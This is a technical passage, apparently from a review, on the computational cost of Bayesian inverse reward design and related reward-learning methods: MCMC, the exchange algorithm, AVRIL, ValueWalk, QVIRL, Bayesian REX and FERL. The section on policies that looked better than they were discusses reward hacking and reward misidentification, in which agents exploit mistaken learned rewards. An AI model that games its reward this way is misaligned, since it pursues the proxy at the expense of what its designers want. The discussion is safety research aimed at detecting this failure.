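Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network could allow candidate rewards that detect lava in an image, but inference would take much more computation. Exact inference was already infeasible in Lavaland. Even with only 50 weights and a small map, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to approximate the normalising constant, and they identify planning as the bottleneck.

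### The constant that doesn't cancel

The numerator of the likelihood, exp(β w·φ), takes little compute. It needs only one planning run with Alice's proxy, and the same feature counts φ can be used for every candidate reward w, because the behaviour depends on the proxy and not on w.

The normalising constant Z(w) takes the most computation. The worked example had only two possible proxies, but in general the weights are real numbers, so there are infinitely many proxies and the sum becomes an integral. Each proxy in that integral requires a separate planning run.

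The agent can't leave out Z(w). In the worked example, the numerator was e^6 whether or not the true reward penalised grass, so the evidence about grass came entirely from Z(w).

Most Bayesian calculations involve an unknown constant, the overall probability of the evidence. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a standard way to avoid computing it. MCMC draws samples from a posterior by moving from one candidate to another. At each step it proposes a new candidate w′ and decides whether to move using the ratio of the posterior probabilities of w′ and the current w. The probability of the evidence cancels from this ratio because it is the same for both candidates, but Z(w) and Z(w′) remain because they differ.

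Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay call a posterior like this *doubly intractable* (*MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions*, 2012, first presented in 2006). MCMC is exact only after infinitely many steps, and here each step requires a computation that is itself infeasible.

### Sampling the proxies

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One of them replaces the integral with a random sample. The agent draws N proxies, plans with each of them, and records their feature counts φ₁ to φ_N. It also plans with the candidate w itself, as if w were a proxy, to get φ_w. The estimate is then

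Z(w) ≈ exp(β w·φ_w) + exp(β w·φ₁) + … + exp(β w·φ_N)

The first term of the paper's formula is w·φ_w, without the β or the exponential that the other terms have. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the term as printed is on a different scale from the others and can be negative, which no term in a normalising constant should be.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say only that including the candidate's own term helped in practice. It probably helps because a small sample can miss the behaviour that scores highest under the candidate. Suppose the agent in the worked example samples a single proxy, and that proxy leads to the dirt path. Without the candidate's own term, the estimate of Z(w) is e^6 whether or not the candidate penalises grass, so Alice's proxy provides no evidence about grass. Including the term adds e^9 for the shortcut to the estimate for the candidate with no grass penalty,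 so Alice's proxy is again about ten times as likely under the candidate that penalises grass.

### The cost in planning runs

Suppose the agent samples 1,000 proxies and evaluates 10,000 candidate rewards. If it planned with all the sampled proxies again for each candidate, it would need 10 million planning runs for them alone. Fortunately, the behaviour that a sampled proxy produces doesn't depend on the candidate true reward, so the agent can plan once per proxy, store the result and rescore it under each candidate. That takes 1,000 runs. The candidates' own behaviours take another 10,000, for a total of 11,000. (Alice's actual proxy adds one more.)

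In a small grid, 11,000 planning runs are manageable. If each run requires an hour of deep reinforcement learning, they take about 15 months on one machine.

An hour per run is plausible. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that training a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm for learning to play games from the screen, easily takes hours. They call repeating it thousands of times "completely untenable". In their own simpler tasks, training a network took minutes. At two minutes per run, the whole computation would still take about 15 days.

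Most of this computation goes into finding the candidates' own behaviours, which is also the hardest part to speed up. The agent can plan with all 1,000 sampled proxies at the same time if it has enough machines, but a Markov chain has to handle its candidates in order, because each proposal starts from where the previous step ended. Using several training environments multiplies the number of runs. Ratner and colleagues sampled their posterior with the Metropolis algorithm, a basic form of MCMC, and their likelihood has a separate normalising constant for each environment. With five environments, the 11,000 runs would become 55,000.

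Mindermann and colleagues drew a pool of 100 proxies, planned with each one in advance and stored the trajectories. Each question offered the designer only a few proxies from this pool, so the normalising constant was a short sum over stored behaviour. They could then compute an exact posterior over a million candidate rewards without doing any more planning while the designer answered questions. To compare this with the original method, in which the designer chooses from all the proxies at once, they had to cut the number of candidate rewards to 10,000.

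### Borrowing a constant from demonstrations

The other approximation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried replaces the integral over proxies with an integral over trajectories. It comes from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward from demonstrations. That method assumes that a demonstrator with true weights w produces a trajectory ξ with a probability proportional to exp(w·φ(ξ)). The approximate likelihood is

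exp(β w·φ) / [∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ]^β

This is exactly the likelihood of seeing β independent demonstrations whose feature counts average φ. The agent therefore plans with Alice's proxy, treats the resulting behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The number of demonstrations, β, is larger when Alice is assumed to be better at designing rewards.

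The integral still depends on w, so the agent has to compute it for every candidate w. This is manageable on a grid, where a robot with four possible moves has about a trillion trajectories of 20 steps, but an algorithm much like an ordinary planner can add them up square by square. That shortcut doesn't work for camera images, because there is no list of squares to work through.

The two constants also treat Alice's alternatives differently, which can change the conclusions. Suppose her classifier labels flower beds as grass, and every proxy she could have written sends the robot through the same flower bed. Even if she minded this, she could not have prevented it. In the original formula, a penalty for flower beds lowers the numerator and every term of Z(w) by the same factor, so Alice's choice of proxy is no evidence about whether she minds the robot driving through them.

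The borrowed constant also counts trajectories that no available proxy would produce, such as one that swerves round the bed. Suppose crossing the bed is worth 12 points to a designer who doesn't mind and 8 to one who does, while swerving is worth 11 to both. If these are the only two trajectories and β is 0.5, the agent calculates that Alice's proxy is about 3.4 times as likely if she doesn't mind. It therefore treats the proxy as evidence of her preference, even though her classifier's limits ruled out any proxy that would produce the swerve.

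### What changes with a neural reward

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the agent can reduce each stored trajectory to its feature counts. For 1,000 proxies and 20 features, that is 20,000 numbers, and rescoring them under a new candidate takes almost no compute. A neural reward generally can't be computed from such a summary, so the agent has to keep every image and run each candidate network on all of them.

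If each of the 1,000 proxies leaves one trajectory of 1,000 images, a single candidate needs a million network passes, and 10,000 candidates need 10 billion. A processor that handled 10,000 images a second would take about 12 days. This is still far less than 11,000 hours of planning, so storing trajectories remains worthwhile. (Rescoring becomes cheap again if all the candidates share every layer of the network except the last, an idea that Mindermann and colleagues mention but did not test.)

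Sampling also requires deciding which proxies are common and which are rare, and this affects how much the agent learns. In the worked example, one of the two possible proxies led to the grass shortcut, and Alice's choice multiplied the odds of a grass penalty by about 20. If only one proxy in a thousand led to the shortcut, the same choice would multiply the odds by just 1.02, because Alice would have been unlikely to come across the option she passed up.

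Drawing weights uniformly is a reasonable convention when there are only a few on a fixed scale. Mindermann and colleagues drew theirs between −9 and 9. Neural networks have no natural equivalent. A tiny network might compute its grass penalty by multiplying two weights, each between 0 and 1. It can represent the same penalties as a single weight between 0 and 1, but if all the weights are drawn uniformly, the penalty is below 0.1 about 33% of the time with two weights and 10% of the time with one. This difference changes Z(w). A large network multiplies weights through many layers, and random weights would probably make it reward patterns of pixels that no designer would think of rewarding.

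Many different networks also produce the same behaviour in the training environment. Some of them compute the same function. For example, a layer of 64 units can be ordered in about 10^89 ways without changing the network's output. Others agree on every training image but differ on lava, so only the prior determines how often the agent finds one that rates lava badly. A prior over network weights implies some belief about lava that nobody chose.

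This redundancy helps with the sampled proxies. Mindermann and colleagues point out that when many rewards lead to the same policy, an agent can discard most of them and still keep most of the possible behaviours, so a pool of 100 could be enough. But with deep reinforcement learning, the agent has to train a policy for each network before it can tell which ones are redundant.

### Removing the constant exactly

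Murray and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the normalising constant without approximating it, called the *exchange algorithm*. When the Markov chain proposes a move from w to w′, the algorithm draws one imaginary observation from the model, assuming that w′ is the truth. In inverse reward design, this would be a proxy written by an imaginary designer whose true reward is w′. Let φ′ be the feature counts that her proxy produces. If the chain is equally likely to propose a move in either direction, the ratio that decides whether it moves is

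[P(w′) / P(w)] × exp(β (w′ − w)·(φ − φ′))

Both normalising constants have cancelled. Apart from the prior, the result depends only on whether switching from w to w′ raises the value of Alice's behaviour more than the value of the imaginary designer's behaviour.

The imaginary observation has to be an exact draw from the model. Murray and colleagues tested the algorithm on two problems where exact draws are possible. One was a Gaussian distribution with one unknown parameter, where they could check the results against the known constant. The other was an Ising model, a 10-by-30 lattice of variables that are each +1 or −1 and are influenced by their neighbours. On both, the algorithm did better than the earlier method they compared it with, at least in the more realistic settings.

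This probably wouldn't reduce the computation needed for inverse reward design. If the agent has a finite list of proxies and has planned with all of them, it can make an exact draw, but it can also compute Z(w) directly by summing over the list. If the list is infinite, the obvious fallback is a second Markov chain that moves among proxies, with a planning run at each step. With 100 inner steps for each of 10,000 candidates, the agent would need a million planning runs, compared with 11,000 for the sampling method.

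The result wouldn't be exact either. According to *Exact and Approximate MCMC for Doubly-intractable Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025), researchers often simulate the imaginary data with an approximate sampler, which makes the exchange algorithm theoretically invalid.

### Inference from demonstrations without repeated planning

Researchers have made more progress on a neighbouring problem, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, where the evidence is a set of demonstrations instead of a designed reward. The usual likelihood gives the probability of each demonstrated action, given the *Q-values* of all the actions available at that moment. An action's Q-value is the expected return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. The normalising constant is a sum over the available actions, which is short when there are few of them. But computing the Q-values for a candidate reward still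 requires solving a planning problem, so the older samplers had to plan again for every candidate.

Chan and van der Schaar avoid this with *variational inference*, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of drawing samples from it. Their method, AVRIL, trains one neural network to output a mean and a variance for the reward of a given state, and a second to output Q-values. The training objective favours Q-values that make the demonstrated actions likely and penalises reward distributions that are far from the prior. A further term requires the reward implied by the Q-values to be probable under the first network's reward distribution. Both networks train at the same time, so the training loop includes no planning.

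AVRIL was tested on intensive care records, where it had to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator and, in a harder version, whether they would also give antibiotics. It was the most accurate of the methods compared on both versions. It also did well in three simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft. These results measure how well AVRIL imitates a demonstrator, not whether its uncertainty is right. The intensive care data can't be used to check its uncertainty because nobody knows the doctors' true reward.

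In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) checked AVRIL's uncertainty in a nine-square grid with a goal worth 10 points and an unsafe square worth −30. AVRIL's posterior made both values extremely unlikely. The researchers attribute this to its single estimate of the Q-values, which constrains the rewards too tightly. The demonstrations also never entered the unsafe square, and AVRIL rated it no lower than most of the others.

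*X-KD* (2026), which uses AVRIL to train one language model to imitate another, identifies a related weakness. The part of the objective that scores the demonstrations doesn't depend on the reward, so the demonstrations influence the reward only through the term that ties the two networks together.

### Starting from the values

ValueWalk, a method proposed by Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, samples Q-values and computes the rewards from them. An action's reward is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the best action available next. If an action has a Q-value of 10, the best next action has a Q-value of 8, and the discount factor is 0.9, then the reward is 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. If the next state is uncertain, the calculation averages over the possibilities. This avoids the planning needed to compute Q-values from rewards.

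The saving grows with the size of the problem. The researchers compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk, an older sampler that plans for each candidate, and measured how many seconds each took per effectively independent sample.

| Squares in the grid | PolicyWalk (seconds) | ValueWalk (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 36 | 9.00 | 0.71 |
| 144 | 246.43 | 0.77 |

ValueWalk is still slow by the standards of neural networks. On the three control tasks from the AVRIL experiments, it took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. But ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to match the expert. It can also represent a posterior of any shape, which matters for caution. In the nine-square grid, the true posterior for the unsafe square had a long tail of very low rewards, which AVRIL's bell curve can't represent because it is symmetric.

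A more recent method, QVIRL, combines the two ideas. Bajgar and colleagues fit a variational distribution to the Q-values and derive the distribution over rewards from it. They compared QVIRL with AVRIL on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, using ValueWalk's samples as the reference. QVIRL's 90% credible intervals contained the true reward for about 90% of states, as they should, while AVRIL's contained it for only about 52%, even though the researchers had used the reference samples to tune AVRIL.

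QVIRL was less accurate about the part of the posterior that covers bad outcomes, which an agent relies on when it plans for the worst case. The researchers used each method to find a risk-averse policy and scored it by its average return over the worst tenth of the rewards in the reference posterior. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best possible under the true reward, ValueWalk's policy scored 62.1 and QVIRL's scored 49.7.

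Bajgar and colleagues also ran QVIRL on the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, with raw pixels as input and 20 demonstrations per game. They describe it as the first Bayesian method of this kind to train on raw pixels. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no posterior. Of the work described here, this comes closest to a posterior over neural rewards from images. But no reference posterior is available for Atari, so the calibration results apply only to the grids.

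Another way to avoid the problem is to choose evidence that has a simple normalising constant. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a reward from pairs of texts, one written by a language model trained to be less toxic and the other by the original model. Their likelihood treats the trained model's text as the preferred one. The normalising constant has only two terms, one for each possible preference, and there is nothing to plan because writing a text counts as a single action. They report that retraining the original model on the inferred reward reduced its toxicity about as much as retraining it on the true reward. The reward was a weighted sum of features from a fixed network, so they didn't have to infer a whole network.

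### Using these methods on a proxy reward

None of these methods takes a designed reward as evidence, but the demonstration approximation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggests how to convert one into demonstrations. An engineer could train an agent on Alice's proxy in the training environment, record its trajectories and give them to ValueWalk or QVIRL. This would replace the 11,000 planning runs with one, followed by one round of inference. If the planning run took an hour and inference took as long as ValueWalk did on the control tasks, the whole calculation would take between 3 and 20 hours.

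The engineer would have to be careful about how much the trajectories count. A trained agent can produce as many of them as anyone cares to record, but they all result from a single decision by Alice. If her proxy is wrong about grass, every trajectory will be wrong about grass in the same way. A method that treated 1,000 of them as independent would become almost certain of her mistake. The engineer would therefore have to scale down the likelihood so that the whole set counted as only β demonstrations. (ValueWalk and QVIRL have a similar parameter of their own, but it describes how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action, not how reliably a designer picks a reward.)

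The flower-bed problem would remain, because inference from demonstrations assumes that the demonstrator could have chosen any action, while Alice could choose only among the behaviours that her possible proxies would produce. Correcting for this would require computing the sum over proxies again, along with its planning runs.

It is also unclear how these methods would rate lava. Bajgar and colleagues note that QVIRL trains its posterior only where it has data, and they recommend adding trajectories from places the expert didn't go. A simulator of the training environment could supply routes that Alice's robot would never take, but none of them would contain lava. The network would have to extrapolate to images of lava, and the method would be useful only if the network became more uncertain on those images. The Atari experiments don't test this, because the demonstrations and the evaluation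 came from the same game.

One search of a preprint archive looked for work that computes the original method's posterior over neural rewards from images. It found only the papers by Hadfield-Menell, Mindermann, Ratner and their colleagues, none of which does this. Their candidate rewards are weighted sums of given features, except for the quadratic rewards in Mindermann and colleagues' paper. Mindermann and colleagues see no conceptual obstacle to realistic environments with non-linear rewards, but leave them to future work. A single search could easily miss a paper that describes the method in different terms, so this doesn't show that nobody has tried.

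## Learning features first and inferring their weights afterwards

A posterior over whole reward networks takes too much computation to infer, so an engineer can train most of the network first and freeze it. This part, the *encoder*, turns each observation into a short list of numbers, which serve as features. The reward is then a weighted sum of features again, and the agent only has to infer the weights.

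A non-linear encoder could solve the earlier two-pixel camera problem, where no weights on the pixels could separate dirt from lava. A feature that measured the difference in brightness between the two pixels would be 0 for dirt and 1 for lava, and a single weight on it would keep the robot off the lava.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) applied this design to Atari games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian REX (Bayesian Reward Extrapolation), produces a posterior over rewards, as inverse reward design does, but uses ranked demonstrations as evidence rather than a designed reward.

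### Training the encoder

The encoder's input is four consecutive frames of the game, or 28,224 numbers, and its output is 64 features. It has to learn these features without access to the true reward. Brown and colleagues train it on four tasks for which the recorded demonstrations already contain the answers, an approach known as self-supervised learning:

- Given the features just before and just after an action, predict the action. The encoder can do this by tracking only the player's own movement.
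- Given the current features and the player's actions, predict the features over the next few steps. This requires information about short-term changes in the game.
- Given two moments from the same demonstration, predict how many steps apart they are. This requires information about long-term progress.
- Given the features, reconstruct the original frames. This encourages the encoder to keep something about everything on the screen.

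A fifth task uses the rankings: given snippets from two demonstrations, the network predicts which comes from the better one. For every task except reconstruction, only one layer separates the features from the prediction, which encourages the encoder to store information in a form that a weighted sum can use.

In an earlier workshop paper, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) suggested training the encoder on either the rankings or the self-supervised tasks. Brown and colleagues combined the two because an encoder trained only on a few rankings might overfit them and miss features that matter to the true reward.

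### Inferring the weights from rankings

Suppose that demonstration j ranks above demonstration i. For a candidate set of weights w, the probability of this ranking is

P(j above i | w) = exp(β w·Φ_j) / [exp(β w·Φ_i) + exp(β w·Φ_j)]

Here Φ_i and Φ_j are the learned features summed over each demonstration, so w·Φ_j is the return of demonstration j under the candidate. If the better demonstration has a return of 3 under the candidate, the worse one has a return of 1, and β is 1, the ranking has a probability of about 0.88. The likelihood of all the rankings is the product of these probabilities.

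The formula has the same exponential form as the likelihood in inverse reward design, but the only alternatives are two existing demonstrations. The normalising constant therefore has two terms, and the agent can compute both without planning or running the game.

Freezing the encoder saves further computation because the agent can compute the feature totals once and store them. For 12 demonstrations and 64 features, scoring a new candidate takes 768 multiplications, plus a little arithmetic for the rankings.

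The sampler is a simple form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with random weights and repeats three steps:

1. Add a little Gaussian noise to the current weights and rescale them so that the squares of the weights add up to 1.
2. Compute the 12 returns under the new weights, and from these the probability of the rankings.
3. Move to the new weights if their posterior probability, divided by that of the current weights, is greater than a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise, count the current weights again.

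The rescaling matters because a candidate that agrees with all the rankings could otherwise keep raising its likelihood just by making its weights larger.

With 66 rankings, one for each pair of the 12 demonstrations, the sampler generated 100,000 candidate rewards in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. Brown and colleagues estimate that standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would need more than 10 hours of training on a graphics processor for a single sample. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century. (The five minutes don't include training the encoder beforehand or training a policy afterwards. Successive samples are also very similar, so in the Atari experiments the researchers kept only every 20th.)

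Rankings can be good evidence when the features are right. Brown and colleagues tested this on 100 random 6-by-6 grids, giving Bayesian REX the four features that determined the true reward. With 20 ranked random trajectories, its policy fell short of the best possible return by 0.006 on average. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with 20 optimal demonstrations, fell short by 0.009. With only two trajectories, which provide a single comparison, the shortfalls were 1.779 for Bayesian REX and 0.044 for the standard method. Bayesian REX also did worse when all its demonstrations were optimal and its rankings came only from placing them above random behaviour.

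### Results in five Atari games

For the Atari tests, the 12 demonstrations for each game came from partly trained agents. Brown and colleagues hid the score and the number of lives from the encoder, but they ranked the demonstrations by the game's own score, which is the true reward. A person ranking the same demonstrations would probably have made some mistakes.

The researchers then trained one policy on the average of the sampled rewards and another on the most probable one. They compared the policies' scores with those of two earlier methods, T-REX and GAIL. T-REX fits a single reward network to the same rankings. GAIL imitates demonstrations and can't use rankings, so they gave it 10 demonstrations comparable to the best of the 12.

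| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, average reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,504.7 | 5,870.3 | 3,335.7 | 355.5 |
| Breakout | 32 | 390.7 | 393.1 | 221.3 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 487.7 | 135.0 | 586.8 | 0.28 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 734.7 | 606.0 | 747.3 | 0.0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,118.8 | 961.3 | 1,032.5 | 370.2 |

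(Two tables in the paper's appendix swap the two Bayesian REX columns. The order here is the main text's, which the paper's separate evaluations in Enduro and Space Invaders support.)

Both Bayesian REX policies beat the best demonstration in every game, and the one trained on the average reward beat T-REX in three of the five. These scores show that the encoder kept enough information for the policies to play these games well, but not whether the posterior's uncertainty is right.

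The encoder's training tasks made a large difference. With only the self-supervised tasks, the policies scored less than 200 in Beam Rider and 0 in Enduro. Evidently, features that help predict what happens in a game do not always help judge how well someone is playing it. Rankings alone worked much better, and in Space Invaders they beat rankings and self-supervised tasks together, with scores of about 1,400 to 1,480.

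### Policies that looked better than they were

Brown and colleagues also use the posterior to judge a policy before anyone relies on it. They run the policy 100 times, average its feature totals and multiply them by each sampled set of weights to get one predicted return per set. The 5th percentile of these predictions is a lower bound that, according to the posterior, the true return has a 95% chance of exceeding.

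They tried this on four partly trained policies per game, labelled A to D from worst to best, and on a policy that does nothing, which survives for a very long time in some games. The table compares the do-nothing policy with policy D and, for Breakout, with the policy trained on the most probable reward.

| Game | Policy | Average prediction | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
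| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | D | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

In all three games, the average prediction is higher for a policy that does nothing than for policy D. The lower bound corrects this ranking in Beam Rider, where predictions for the policy that does nothing, which lasts 99,994 steps, vary widely across the sampled rewards. Brown and colleagues suggest that such bounds could help detect reward hacking.

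The bound is less useful in Breakout. It rates doing nothing below policy D, but it gives by far the lowest rating to the policy with the highest true score. The researchers think this is because the demonstrations never scored more than 32 points, so the rankings couldn't rule out that the player should hit only the lower layers of bricks. A cautious agent would therefore have rejected a very good policy because it was unfamiliar.

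In Seaquest, the lower bound fails completely. The average predictions, divided by game length, are about 0.025 points per step for both policy D and doing nothing. This suggests that the bound failed because the sampled rewards, on average, gave the agent points for surviving and hardly distinguished good play from doing nothing. The method's prior may have contributed to this, because it excludes any weights that give the worst demonstration a negative return.

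Length doesn't explain every error. In another Beam Rider test, Brown and colleagues cut all the recordings to 2,000 steps. A policy trained on the learned reward had almost twice the average prediction of a policy trained on the true score (68.1 against 36.7) and almost twice the lower bound (38.1 against 19.5), but its true score was less than a third as high (649.4 against 2,135.2).

### Rewards that rely on incidental features

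In the Atari demonstrations, longer games tended to have higher scores, so a reward for survival agreed with most of the rankings. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of error systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that it gets worse when the input includes distractor features with no causal effect on the reward, when the stated preferences are noisy, and when the learner observes only part of the state. Optimising a mistaken reward tended to push the policy away from the reward's training data, into states with high predicted but low true reward.

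*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates this to a well-known failure in the game CoinRun. In training, the coin is always on the right, so agents can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

A posterior over weights can help here if the encoder has a separate feature for each explanation. Suppose one feature records whether the agent got the coin and another records whether it reached the right-hand end. In training, the two are always equal, so a reward for either one fits the rankings equally well, and the samples include both. When the coin later appears on the left, some sampled rewards favor going left and others favor going right. T-REX fits a single reward, so it would not reveal this ambiguity.

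More evidence can also correct this kind of error. In Seaquest, Brown and colleagues added one recording of the policy that does nothing, ranked it appropriately and ran the sampler again. The average prediction for doing nothing fell from 2,471.6 to −321.7, well below those of the other policies. In Breakout, they added one recording of doing nothing and one of the high-scoring policy, which corrected both predictions. Only the weights changed, so the features must already have distinguished these policies. However, the corrections required someone to notice the problem and supply the right ranking.

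### Replacing the rankings with a designed reward

The obvious way to use Bayesian REX for inverse reward design is to rank trajectories by the designer's proxy. An engineer would train an agent on Alice's proxy in the training environment, save trajectories from different stages of training, rank them by proxy return and run the sampler as before. None of the papers discussed here tests this approach.

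It would also treat the proxy as better evidence than it is. Suppose the true penalty for a grass square is 3 points, as in the worked example, but Alice wrote 10. The dirt path is still the best route in training, so she has no reason to notice her mistake. Two of the recordings show worse routes, one over 14 squares of dirt and the other over 5 squares of dirt and 2 of grass. The route with grass earns 9 points under the true reward but −5 under the proxy, while the all-dirt route earns 6 under both. The proxy therefore ranks the two routes in the wrong order, and the sampler would treat that ranking as evidence that the penalty for a grass square is more than 4.5 points.

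The original method avoids this error because it assumes that Alice's proxy leads to good behaviour in training, not that the proxy correctly ranks every pair of bad routes. Either of these two routes would affect the method's likelihood only if another proxy she might have written would have produced that route.

As with demonstrations generated from a proxy, the engineer would also have to scale down the likelihood, because all of the comparisons follow from one formula that Alice wrote. A set of 1,000 recordings, for example, provides 499,500 comparisons.

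A more faithful construction would keep the frozen encoder but use the original likelihood, with a fixed pool of alternative proxies like the one Mindermann and colleagues used. The engineer would plan once with each proxy and store the learned feature totals of the resulting behaviour. It is also untested, and leaves out each candidate's own best behaviour, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found useful to include.

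In principle, either construction could leave the agent uncertain about lava, as inverse reward design does, but only if the encoder gives lava different features from familiar terrain.

### When lava and dirt have the same features

Suppose an encoder trained on dirt and grass has a feature for bare ground, which is 1 for a square of dirt and 0 for a square of grass. Lava is bare too, so the encoder gives it the same features as dirt. The robot faces the same choice as before, between a crossing over three squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour over ten squares of dirt. Its posterior contains three candidate weights for bare ground, and reaching the target is worth 20 points. (The figures are again invented.)

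| Route | Squares of bare ground | Return if weight is −0.5 | Return if weight is −1 | Return if weight is −2 | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava crossing | 4 | 18 | 16 | 12 | −83 |
| Detour | 10 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The crossing is better under every candidate, so even an agent that plans for the worst case drives into the lava. The agent also has no reason to hesitate, because the predicted returns vary by 6 points for the crossing and 15 for the detour, which makes the route through the lava look less risky.

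No other weight would help. If the agent made lava worth −100, dirt would be worth −100 too. The crossing would then score −380 and the detour −980, so the robot would still cross. More evidence about dirt would only make the agent more confident. In the earlier colour example, the agent could see that orange lava differed from red brick, even though no weighted sum could use the difference properly. Here, the encoder removes the difference before inference starts.

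The main weakness of the two-stage design is that the posterior over the weights covers uncertainty about how much each feature matters, but not about whether the features are the right ones.

An encoder could easily lose the difference between lava and dirt. If a robot moves the same way over both, the encoder doesn't need to distinguish them to predict the robot's actions or progress. It can't learn the difference from rankings that include no lava. The reconstruction task encourages it to preserve what terrain looks like, but only for the terrain in its training images. The encoder might still happen to give lava unusual features, and the posterior might then be suitably uncertain, but the engineer can't check this without images of lava.

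Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are safe only if the encoder was trained well, the preferences are accurate and the sampler has explored the posterior properly. They leave to future work the detection of missing features, which are hard to identify by inspection. In Space Invaders, the frames their encoder reconstructed seemed to leave out the player's ship. The researchers think the features probably still contained the ship's position, but the reconstruction doesn't confirm it.

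### Adding a learned feature to a list made by hand

An engineer who doesn't trust an encoder to find every important feature can start with hand-made features and train a network to add the missing ones. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, using comparisons between pairs of simulated drives as evidence.

The reward had four hand-designed features, for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions, and a fifth learned by a small neural network. The 15 participants, all licensed drivers, each compared 100 pairs of trajectories. The researchers used 70 of each participant's comparisons to train the network and 30 to choose among 40 training runs. They then tested the rewards on 75 further comparisons from each participant.

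The added feature improved prediction accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 participants. The exception was the participant whose choices the hand-made features already predicted best. Almost everyone's ideal trajectory looked the same with only the hand-made features, but the trajectories differed once the new feature was added. All the new trajectories were safe except the one for the participant whose predictions hadn't improved.

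Katz and colleagues also found a feature that their network couldn't have learned from any amount of preference data, because its inputs included the distance to the other car but not whether that car was ahead or behind. When they mapped one participant's learned feature for different positions of the other car, the map was the same in front as behind. After they added an input that showed whether the gap between the cars was growing or shrinking, the map showed that this participant preferred to be in front.

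The study doesn't show how well a posterior would handle such a gap. The researchers kept a posterior over the four hand-made weights while choosing questions, but then trained the network and all five weights by gradient descent, which gives a single reward. They also chose the questions using only the hand-made features, so the questions weren't designed to reveal what was missing.

### Asking people to teach the missing feature

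*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), in which people teach a robot each feature directly. For example, to teach a robot arm the feature "closeness to a laptop", a person holds the arm above the laptop, where the feature should be highest, and moves it away until the feature should be zero. The recording of this movement is called a *feature trace*.

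A trace provides many comparisons because the feature should fall from each position to the next. A trace of 31 positions, about the average in the experiments, contains 465 ordered pairs. A neural network learns to give the earlier position in each pair a higher value. It also learns to give one value to the start of every trace and a lower value to the end of every trace.

FERL can detect that a feature is missing. When a person pushes the arm during a task, the robot calculates how its known features changed and finds the most efficient push that would have produced the same change. Suppose the robot's only known features are the height of the arm and the angle of a cup, and the person pushes the arm sideways, away from a laptop. The push barely changes either feature, so almost no force would have produced the same change. The robot infers that the person was probably reacting to a feature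 it lacks, and asks for feature traces.

Bobu and colleagues tested FERL on a real Jaco arm, the same kind of arm that Ratner and colleagues had simulated. In each of three tasks, the robot started with two features and an expert taught it a third. They compared FERL with a neural network that learned a reward from demonstrations and was also given the two original features. FERL's rewards were closer to the true reward with every amount of data, up to 10 traces or demonstrations, even though a demonstration contained about twice as many positions as a trace.

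Twelve people without experience of FERL, most of them with a technical background, also taught a simulated arm three features, giving 10 traces for each. Their features were less accurate than the experts', though not significantly so, and much more accurate than untrained networks. When the robot was missing only one feature, FERL used theirs and beat the network that learned from demonstrations. When the robot had to build the whole reward from their features, FERL had no reliable advantage. The comparison favoured the other method because its demonstrations came from an expert moving the real arm, while the novices dragged a simulated arm with a mouse.

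The inputs were also much simpler than images. The network received either 27 numbers giving the positions of the arm's joints and the objects in the scene, or the orientation of the hand. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly difficult to train on positions and orientations together, because the network picked up accidental correlations between them, so they report results only for networks that used one or the other.

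FERL's learned features could be used with other kinds of evidence, including a designed reward, but Bobu and colleagues tested them only with demonstrations and corrections. FERL could help with lava if Alice thought of lava and taught the robot about it, or if someone was there to push the robot away the first time it got too close. An earlier paper on the method, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), suggests that the robot could make teaching more efficient by training several networks on the same traces and asking for new traces that start where the networks disagree.

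## What disagreement among reward networks reveals

A *reward ensemble* is a set of reward networks that an engineer trains separately on the same task. She treats the reward as well determined where the networks give similar scores and as uncertain where their scores differ. An ensemble of five requires five training runs but no normalising constant, so it takes far less computation than a posterior over whole reward networks.

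The language model tests described here use preference comparisons as evidence rather than a designed reward. An engineer could also build an ensemble from Alice's proxy by training each network to reproduce the proxy's values in the training environment. That would treat those values as correct, which inverse reward design avoids. Ensembles have much the same limits with either kind of evidence.

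### Building an ensemble and combining its scores

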